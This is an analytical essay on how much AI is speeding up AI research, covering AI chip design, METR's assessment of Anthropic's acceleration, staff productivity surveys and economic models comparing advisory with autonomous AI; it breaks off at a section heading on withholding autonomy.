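Members of the AlphaChip team have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company that aims to use AI to design chips and use those chips to improve AI. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, puts the company's value at $4 billion after its first large funding round.

The new company has moved beyond narrow systems. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a language model the company trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens. The company reports a score of 80.5 on a test of coding agents, slightly ahead of much larger American models that anyone can download. A private version of the model powers the company's chip-design platform.

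This change matters for self-improvement. A chip with an AlphaChip layout may help Google train a better language model, but that model doesn't make AlphaChip any better at placing macros. If a language model designs the chips, as Ricursive Intelligence intends, or suggests simpler circuits for them, as AlphaEvolve has done, then a better model can design better chips, which can train an even better model. Ricursive Intelligence's route, however, relies on a model built to work as an agent.

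Other companies make similar claims. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip that its system had designed and checked in under two weeks from a specification written by two people. The company says Redwood runs at 1.75 times the speed of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano and uses much less power, according to 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, a Chinese news report. But nobody had yet manufactured Redwood, and the company projected these figures from measurements of the design running on a reprogrammable chip. The Jetson is also a small chip for robots and similar devices, not for training large models.

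### If every claim is true

According to the *Nature* paper, AlphaChip could save thousands of hours of human effort per generation of chips. Five thousand hours, for example, is about two and a half years of one engineer's work, which is useful but small for a project of this size. Calendar time matters more for the pace of AI. As an illustration, if a new chip took two years to develop and AlphaChip saved six weeks, the cycle would be about 6% shorter.

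If chips also double in performance with each generation, they would improve by 44% a year instead of 41%. After ten years, they would be about 40 times as good as at the start instead of 32 times. Tadepalli's estimate implies that 54% of recent AI progress came from hardware. If all of that part speeds up by 6%, then:

overall pace = 0.54 × 1.06 + 0.46 ≈ 1.03

An advance that would have taken 24 months would arrive about three weeks sooner. Even this estimate overstates the gain, because much of the growth in computing power comes from buying more chips, which AlphaChip doesn't affect. The estimate also assumes that the whole chip is finished six weeks earlier. Engineers lay out many blocks at the same time, so if even one difficult block still takes people the usual time, the chip may be finished no earlier.

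Better layouts can also save power. If the whole chip used 3.8% less power, as the five blocks did, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply could run about 4% more chips. At a doubling every two years, this one-time gain is worth about another six weeks of hardware progress. Later chips keep the advantage, but it grows only if AlphaChip's lead over other methods grows.

AI could have a much larger effect if it shortened the rest of the design process. 虎嗅网 reports that AI is cutting chip design from 18–24 months to under a year, and that OpenAI and Broadcom had a chip ready for manufacture after about nine months. Mirhoseini and colleagues also argued that quick layouts would let engineers compare many more overall designs, which could improve a chip far more than moving its macros. If new generations arrived twice as often and each still improved as much as usual, the same formula would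 give an overall pace of about 1.5. That is close to an upper limit, because faster design does not make factories improve faster, and each generation would probably bring a smaller improvement.

The hardware loop is also slow. Google sent Trillium for manufacture in October 2022 and still described it as its latest TPU in September 2024. A company can start using a better kernel within days or weeks, but it has to have a better chip manufactured and then install thousands of them before it can train a better model on them. If the AI that designs chips only gives advice, waiting for a person's approval adds little to a cycle that already takes years.

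### Judging claims that AI is improving AI

The dispute has received far more attention than its importance for the pace of AI warrants. Researchers have argued for years about layouts that may be a few per cent better or worse, but by simple arithmetic, even the most favourable answer changes the pace by only a few per cent. It therefore helps to estimate the size of the effect before debating a claim like this. That estimate depends on what share of the whole process the improvement covers, which companies often leave out.

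Google's use of AlphaChip in TPUs shows that its layouts were good enough for a real product, which is impressive because a bad layout could ruin a very expensive project. But it doesn't show how they compared with the layouts Google would otherwise have used, and AlphaChip's effect on AI progress depends on that difference. If commercial software would have done just as well, Google could have used AlphaChip for every TPU without speeding up AI at all.

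The result can also depend on how each method is set up. Simulated annealing did poorly when AlphaChip's creators set it up and well when their critics did, and AlphaChip did badly when critics left out its pre-training. This can happen without either side cheating, since people naturally work hardest on the method they believe in. A company's claim deserves more trust if someone who doubted it set up the competing method.

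The most relevant evidence on both sides came from inside Google. "Stronger Baselines" and the blind test both used TPU blocks and reached opposite conclusions, and nobody outside the company can repeat either one. The same difficulty will arise whenever an AI company reports that its models are speeding up its own research, because outsiders can't see the work and insiders usually have a reason to want a particular answer.

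## What has been observed inside a leading laboratory

In August 2026, Anthropic let an outside group examine its internal records to judge whether AI was speeding up its research. METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with open-source developers, assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

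### A capability index that bends in late 2025

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for this lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had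 an unusually slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later rise look bigger.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. It is uncertain how far this carries over to open-ended work. The models are also approaching the top scores on many benchmarks.

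The data look more like a sustained faster pace than a one-time jump, but a year is too short to show whether the pace is still increasing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer unreleased models make this much less likely, because they also lie above the old trend. METR dated each of them by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

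Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. One evaluator had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that evaluator's work.

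Still, the redactions don't all favour one side. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR therefore went somewhat further than the company that gave it access, which is some reason to trust it.

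### The part that METR credits to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't a cause of the faster pace. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), AI probably accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors played a larger role in late 2025. The 80% figure is a subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain.

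Anthropic staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times.

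### From a doubled pace to tenfold labour

A doubled pace implies that researchers themselves have sped up by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more, in three steps. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

1. **From overall progress to software.** Capabilities depend on software and on training compute. If training compute grew no faster than before, software has to supply the whole increase, so software progress must have more than doubled. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3 times the old pace, then widens this to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.
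2. **From software to labour.** Cotra uses the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights for labour and experiment compute. Multiplying the pace of software progress by 2 to 3 then takes the square of that, or 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** A company that makes discoveries faster also runs out of easy ones sooner. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI has to add more labour every month just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra arrives at about 10.

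The third step can matter a great deal. If research effort had to double every year to maintain the old pace, maintaining twice that pace would require effort to quadruple every year, with AI supplying the extra factor of 2. After six months, AI would need to have raised effort by a further factor of 1.4, which means doubling labour if the chips stay on their old trend. The range of 4 to 9 then becomes 8 to 18.

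A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense would be as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside. She stresses that this differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, since ten people get in each other's way. She thinks the company probably couldn't have sped up its research this much however many people it hired. Her figure is close to the roughly 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff report informally, though such reports are weak evidence.

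If the uplift is 10, Amdahl's law implies that people do at most a tenth of the work the same research would once have required of them. That would be hard to achieve with a model that only gives advice. But the square in Cotra's second step assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend.

### Extra chips for extra ideas

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts this assumption. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

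software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers *K* times as productive, they have *K* times as many ideas ready to test. Each extra chip is then more useful, so the company has a strong incentive to increase its experiment compute by the same factor. If it does, software progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, or *K*. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%. AI's share of the acceleration therefore falls to 44%, which is 55% of METR's 80%.

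METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can run many more experiments without making its largest training runs grow any faster. But Tadepalli is inferring what a sensible company would do, and Anthropic may not have been able to do it, because chips are scarce and it also needs them to train its final models and serve customers. If it increased experiment compute only by the square root of *K*, AI would account for about 57% of the acceleration by the same arithmetic.

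Revenue has given Anthropic money for more chips. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. But only growth above the earlier trend can explain an acceleration, and revenue figures don't show how many chips went to experiments.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, there would have been no gain without AI, and METR could reasonably credit AI with all of it. But if a regulator capped experiment compute, the company would lose much of the gain even if it kept using AI. Tadepalli has this case in mind and argues that his result favours such a cap.

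His argument also changes Cotra's estimate. The table below uses the earlier estimate that software accounts for 46% of progress and METR's figure of 80% for AI. It doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. The last column counts any extra chips as part of AI's 80%.

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's part alone | Software pace this requires | Labour uplift, experiment compute on its old trend | Labour uplift, experiment compute raised in step |
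|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 2.6 |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 17 | 4.1 |

In the middle row, the uplift that researchers need falls from 6.6 to 2.6 if the chips keep up. By Amdahl's law, people could then still be doing 38% of the original work, compared with 15% if the chips don't keep up. So if Tadepalli is right, a laboratory that could pay for the experiments could reach a similar pace with far less automation. A model that only gives advice might well be enough for an uplift of 2.6.

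### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Its introduction instead compares with 2021 to 2025.) Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

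Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what it might imply about research. He assumed that before AI, researchers spent half their time coding and half on everything else, such as thinking and planning experiments. If AI helps only with the code, and the two halves combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula:

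labour uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The estimated uplift changes very little if coding is easier or harder to substitute for other work than this formula assumes. If coding and other work are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers with plenty of code would move to other tasks and spend 17% of their time coding. To write eight times as much code, they would need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive, and their uplift would be 2.7. If the two are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers would spend 83% of their time coding. Each hour would need to be only 4.8 times as productive, and their uplift would be 2.9.

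The quality of the code matters more. In METR's trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 lowers the uplift to 2.1. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Anthropic gives the example of more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but without AI nobody would have done it. One of Kwa's colleagues thought that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that half of it might have very little value, which would lower the uplift to about 1.6.

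Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5. Researchers could be gaining more, because he assumes that AI helps only with code. But his figure is much closer to the last column of the table above than to Cotra's 10.

The quarterly figures also allow a rough check on timing. Kwa puts code per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next and 8 times in the one after that. Converting each figure to an uplift by his method, and then to an overall pace by the same formulas as before, gives:

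| Quarter | Labour uplift | Overall pace, experiment compute on its old trend | Overall pace, experiment compute raised in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Early 2026 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

By spring 2026, help with coding could explain most of the measured pace of 1.9, but only if Anthropic also ran many more experiments. It can't explain much of the acceleration in late 2025, partly because the models that appeared then came from research done in the preceding months, when staff were writing even less code. This supports METR's judgement that something other than AI mattered a lot at first.

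### From copied snippets to agents

At first glance, Anthropic's history seems to offer a comparison between AI that only advises and AI that acts on its own. The company says that from 2023 to 2025 its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. Coding agents that wrote and edited whole files followed in 2025. Today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

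Code per engineer stayed flat through 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. The faster growth in capabilities also came in the agent period. On a simple reading, this timing would suggest that AI research benefited only from autonomy and not from advice.

That reading goes too far, because the models themselves also improved. Anthropic puts Claude's time horizon at about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours two years later. Early chatbots also had very little research taste, as the low TasteVal scores of GPT-4 and o1 show. The chatbot years therefore show how much a laboratory gains from the advice of weak models. No laboratory is known to have spent a year with a model as good as Opus 5.5 that could only answer questions.

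Lines of code are also a poor measure of the value of advice. A researcher who drops a bad experiment on a chatbot's advice saves days of chip time and writes less code. The capability index would in principle reflect such gains, but METR's comparison starts in March 2024, when staff were already using chatbots, so any benefit from them is part of the baseline.

Running the code does have a real advantage, because the first version of a program often fails. With a chatbot, a person has to run the program, copy the error message back and try again. Suppose that an experiment takes 12 hours to code by hand. If the chatbot's version needs ten corrections, and each takes the researcher ten minutes, the work takes 100 minutes. An agent that makes the corrections itself might need only ten minutes of the researcher's time. But if a better model gets the program right after two corrections, the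 chatbot's total falls to 20 minutes. For a single experiment, then, better reasoning can replace much of what autonomy provides. It helps less when a researcher wants to run thirty experiments at once. (These figures are invented, and an agent's work may need checking too.)

Some of the most striking results at Anthropic also come from tasks that a program can score. The company regularly gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs don't speed up this much. Claude ran and timed the code itself, but a fixed search loop could do that instead.

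In another project, agents tried to train a strong model using only a weaker one as its supervisor. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Because these agents designed every experiment themselves, it is less certain that a search loop could have replaced them.

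### What Claude would have tried next

One of Anthropic's tests comes much closer to measuring advice. The company found moments in real research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction before correcting course. It showed various models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

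Across 129 such moments, which Anthropic chose because the researcher had done badly, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, models made a better suggestion only about 20% of the time. The models only had to suggest a step, so a non-autonomous model could have done equally well.

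If the two kinds of moment had been equally common, always following Mythos Preview would have improved on the researcher's choice in roughly 42% of cases, which might be worse than ignoring it. However, a researcher who could recognise the better suggestions would gain in both situations. The value of advice at this level depends heavily on the person receiving it, which is a reason, apart from safety, to keep an expert involved for now.

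### An earlier acceleration at OpenAI

Anthropic's acceleration may have had little to do with AI doing research. After METR's report appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year, that OpenAI's models had changed in a very similar way in 2024. Their scores on the public index suddenly began to rise about twice as fast, then continued on a roughly straight line. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to use large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

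Anthropic's models show no such speedup in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests this could be the same improvement in training, reached later by a different company. Each of the two companies sped up once, but the best models across the industry haven't sped up twice, as they should have if reasoning training had doubled the pace and AI systems doing research had then doubled it again.

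Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, also finds that the best scores began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four measures, but it found no acceleration on the fourth. Even in that analysis, it couldn't isolate the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer over the same few months.

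This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and it fits METR's own view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It also weakens the argument that a lasting change in pace must come from AI's help, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR's main advantage is that its staff saw internal measures of training that nostalgebraist couldn't see. They still thought AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but their reasons are redacted.

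If a better training method made the line steeper, the line should stay straight or flatten as the method matures. If AI's help is the main cause, the line should keep getting steeper as the models improve, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. Another year of scores would therefore be much more useful for distinguishing between these explanations than the past year's scores have been.

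In 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, put the AI-generated share of Google's new code at 50%, compared with Anthropic's figure of over 80%. The companies may count differently, but if coding agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, progress in Google's models should have accelerated less over the same period, after allowing for any difference in computing power.

### Records that could separate the causes

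Reasoning ability, the number of experiments and autonomy all increased at Anthropic at nearly the same time, so a single curve for the whole company can't show what each contributed. The company probably has records that could separate their effects.

| Record | What it would help to separate |
|---|---|
| Experiment compute, month by month | Tadepalli's explanation from Cotra's |
| Number of experiments, and average gain from each | More testing from better choices |
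| Dates when each team first let Claude run code | Autonomy from better models |
| Progress after a new model arrives, with permissions unchanged | Better models from autonomy |
| Dates when training methods changed | AI's help from reasoning training |

The second record is the most relevant to models that only advise. If Anthropic now runs five times as many experiments and learns slightly less from each one, the acceleration comes from easier coding and plentiful chips, and agents are very useful for running more experiments. If it runs about as many as before but learns twice as much from each, the acceleration comes from choosing better experiments, which a person could also do by asking a model for advice. The researcher who told METR that people now try far more ideas was describing the first case, but one interview can't show how common it is.

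The third record would come closest to a natural experiment. If some teams let Claude run code in March 2025 and others waited until June, both groups had the same models in between, so any difference in their progress would be evidence about the effect of autonomy. The teams that moved first were probably the keenest, so the comparison would have to account for how fast each team was already improving. It would also need a measure of useful results, because counting lines of code would bias the comparison towards the agents.

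OpenAI and Google could make the same comparisons. They probably adopted agents and changed training methods at different times from Anthropic, so an evaluator with access to all three companies could check whether progress sped up after the agents, the new training methods, or the chips arrived.

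## What researchers say about their own speed-up

AI companies don't publish most of the records that could separate these causes, but asking researchers how much AI helps them is easy. Anthropic has repeatedly asked its employees, and their answers have risen from a gain of about 50% in 2025 to an informal figure of about 12 times in autumn 2026. Part of that rise may come from changes in who answered, what the company asked and how it averaged the replies.

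### Anthropic's staff surveys

| Date | What staff estimated | Who answered | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | How much more they got done in the same time, in bands of 20 percentage points | 132 people | 1.5 |
| November 2025 | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20, all heavy users | Median 2, mean over 3 |
| February 2026 | Productivity gain with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
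| March 2026 | Productivity with Mythos Preview, compared with no AI at all | 130 | Median and geometric mean about 4 |
| Autumn 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | About 12 |

Opus 4.6 was the better model, yet the median stayed at 2 and the mean fell. With so few people, one reply can change the result a lot. The 16 estimated gains for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, and dropping the highest would cut the mean from 152% to about 115%.

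Anthropic used a geometric mean in its system card for Mythos Preview, the document that reports the model's abilities and risks. A geometric mean gives extreme answers less weight than an ordinary mean does. For three answers, it is the cube root of their product. If the answers are 1.3, 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 2.8, the ordinary mean is 3.8 and the median is 2. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat lower than 4.

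The median doubled between February and March, when Anthropic also switched from asking 16 people to polling 130 on Slack. Mythos Preview was a much better model, so some of the increase is probably real. The figure of 12 is harder to interpret because it seems to come from informal reports rather than a published survey.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticised one of these surveys, probably the one with 16 people. Anthropic had used the survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the results were little evidence either way because the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the questions poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people judge their own gains badly, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR still agreed,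 based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. It added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

### One researcher, several honest answers

Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 hours on everything else. AI now makes her coding ten times faster, and she still divides her week the same way. How much faster has AI made her?

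| Question | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How much faster are the tasks that AI helps with most? | 10 times |
| How long would this week's work have taken without AI? | 220 hours, or 5.5 times as long |
| How long would it have taken to produce equally valuable work without AI? | About 3.2 times as long |
| How much faster could she do her old week's work now? | 1.8 times |

(The third answer assumes that coding and other work combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights.)

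A vague question about "productivity" can have several correct answers, and a researcher can choose any of them. People who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks that used to take up their time and now take minutes. They may not yet have noticed which slow tasks fill the rest of the week. Averaging more people's answers doesn't remove this bias if they all make the same mistake. Even accurate answers can overstate the gain to a company whose staff all share the same chips.

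METR (2026) tried to separate these meanings in a survey conducted between February and April 2026 of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. The median answer was that AI made their tasks 3 times as fast, but on three questions about the value of their work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

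These answers may also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers' guesses had been in METR's early-2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample may not be typical.

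Researchers can also estimate speed-up from records of what people did with AI instead of asking them. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of sessions with Claude's coding agent from seven of its staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By this method, AI sped up the tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the true uplift. They cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent, so, like self-reports, they are biased toward the tasks that AI helped most.

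### From a fourfold gain to a change in pace

Ryan Greenblatt asked what it would mean if the Mythos survey were right in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He took the claim to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical staff had no AI but did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. If experiment compute doesn't change, his formula gives:

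software pace = 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1

He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs:

overall pace = 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.8

A fourfold gain in labour therefore makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, or about 1.5 times using Tadepalli's estimate that software accounts for 46% of progress. The result also depends on the exponent, which Greenblatt thinks could plausibly be as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7. Those values would change the 1.8 to 1.3 or 2.1.

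| Labour uplift | Where the number comes from | Overall pace by Greenblatt's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | Greenblatt's own guess for Mythos Preview | 1.2 |
| 4 | The staff survey | 1.8 |
| 12 | Informal reports in autumn 2026 | 2.9 |
| 40 | What Anthropic said a doubled pace would require | 5.4 |

Greenblatt doubted that the real uplift was anywhere near 4. He thought well-informed employees would put it closer to 1.5. In February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had estimated the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20%. The mean answer in that month's staff survey was 2.5, which would make the overall pace about 1.4 by the same formula.

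The last row of the table shows a much larger disagreement. Anthropic said in April that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the labour uplift it observed. Greenblatt calculates that an uplift of about 5 would be enough. Kwa (2026) gets 3.5 from the same formula because he counts only research progress and leaves out larger training runs. Anthropic could still be right if it meant that staff would have to answer "40" instead of "4" in a loosely worded poll, but in that case the "4" doesn't mean a fourfold uplift.

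Under Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 12 would nearly triple the pace, but METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. Staff may be overestimating the uplift, or ideas may be getting harder to find. Cotra assumed the latter when she estimated an uplift of about 10.

### Five researchers and a 900-fold workforce

Staff surveys cover current tools. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about a far more extreme case, in which 30 digital copies would replace each employee. The copies would be equally skilled but think 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate. The interviews took place in March 2024, long before the models in Anthropic's surveys existed.

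Most of the five said the main bottleneck was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour wouldn't speed up progress enormously. Overall, they expected progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, but were very uncertain.

| Researcher | Expected effect on progress | Faster experimental work from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' progress in 4 to 5 | 15% |
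| 2 | 5 years' progress in 18 months | Some, but less than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' progress in 3 | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 10 years' progress in 3 to 4 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 10 years' progress in 1 to 2 | 10–15% |

This disagreement is about as wide as the one among economists. If the 900-fold gain counts only as extra labour, the earlier growth formulas give an overall pace of 2.3 when ρ = −0.5 and 14 when ρ = 0.

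The researchers also disagreed about what would happen after the initial speed-up. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress to take under four months but ten years' worth to take at least three years, so the pace would fall sharply once the easy gains ran out. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven years' worth to take at most another year, so progress would accelerate.

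The last column of the table is the most relevant to a model that only gives advice, since such a model could help design better experiments. Researchers who expected small gains argued that competent researchers already choose experiments well, or that noisy results limit how well anyone can choose them. Another researcher thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that AI might find more of them. TasteVal has since provided some evidence for this more optimistic view, though only for small experiments with quick feedback.

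The interviewers didn't ask what would happen with less compute, which would have tested the compute bottleneck more directly. Greenblatt's formula implies that halving experiment compute would slow software progress by about 27%. A researcher who thinks compute strictly limits progress should expect a slowdown closer to 50%.

### The forecasting pilot

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked two groups to estimate the probability that AI would progress as much within some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. One group consisted of eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. The other consisted of ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting contests.

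The measure was "effective compute", which combines the gains from larger training runs and better algorithms. If a new model is trained with twice as much computing power, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold.

| Group | Median probability | If AI beats researchers on open-ended, month-long projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI forecasting experts | 20% | 20.5% |
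| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites the pilot for a rise in forecasters' estimates to 18% in this scenario, but that figure is the median for superforecasters only. The experts' median barely moved, even though the scenario describes AI that outperforms people at the kind of research that is now hardest for AI. Either the experts already expected such AI, or they thought that other bottlenecks would remain. They did consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

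The deadline also lowers the estimates, because the hypothetical abilities were to arrive by 2027, leaving little time for a full two-year period of rapid progress. The pilot had only 18 participants, some of whom may have understood the questions differently, so it mainly shows that informed people disagreed in 2025 about a basic question. None of the questions covered AI that only advises.

### Advice or delegated work

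Anthropic has not published a separate figure for the speed-up from help with thinking. In the 2025 survey, reported in full in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff did rate Claude's effect on different kinds of task. Anthropic found that they used it most often to fix errors and understand existing code. A model can explain code or suggest a correction without acting on its own. But staff could use the same tool for both advice and action, so the survey can't show how much of the 50% gain would have remained if Claude had been unable to act.

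By spring 2026, most of the speed-up seems to have come from delegated work. The Mythos system card attributes the acceleration mainly to engineering execution and much less to research judgement. Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major discoveries on its own, and found that in some cases the model had instead executed a person's specified approach well. Wilmers and colleagues also found that Anthropic's hiring managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgement, and care less about technical expertise and implementation. One would expect this shift if AI had made execution easy.

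Staff also reported that Mythos Preview was worse than an engineer at the company's L4 grade at managing its own work on vague, week-long tasks. That matters little if a person directs every step. But other reported weaknesses, including in taste, checking its own claims and understanding the organisation's priorities, would also make its advice worse.

In one example from the system card, acting improved Claude's answer. A user asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row. Claude answered yes, but gave a false explanation for some related code. It then changed its answer to no, citing documentation from memory. When the user asked it to test this, Claude sent two user messages in a row and the interface accepted them. A model that could not act would have left the user with the wrong answer, though the user could have run the same test in about a minute.

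Surveys can pick up advice that company records miss, such as a warning that led a researcher to drop a bad experiment. Companies could ask staff which experiments they cancelled or redesigned in the past month because of a model's answer, and how many chip-hours each would have used.

Interviewers could also ask researchers how many times faster they would have to work without AI to match their present output, then ask the same about the output they would have with a version of the model that could only answer questions. If the answers were 4 and 3, the ability to act would increase labour uplift by about a third. Researchers who exaggerate both answers by the same factor would still give the right ratio. But they may exaggerate the value of agents more, since a program written overnight is easier to remember than a good suggestion.

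METR has proposed a way to make such answers more reliable. The median participant in its survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR suggests repeating this question with a real chance that participants lose access. An AI company could withdraw only the model's permission to act and see how much extra pay its researchers demanded to work from its advice alone.

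## Does a faster pace defeat the case for withholding autonomy?

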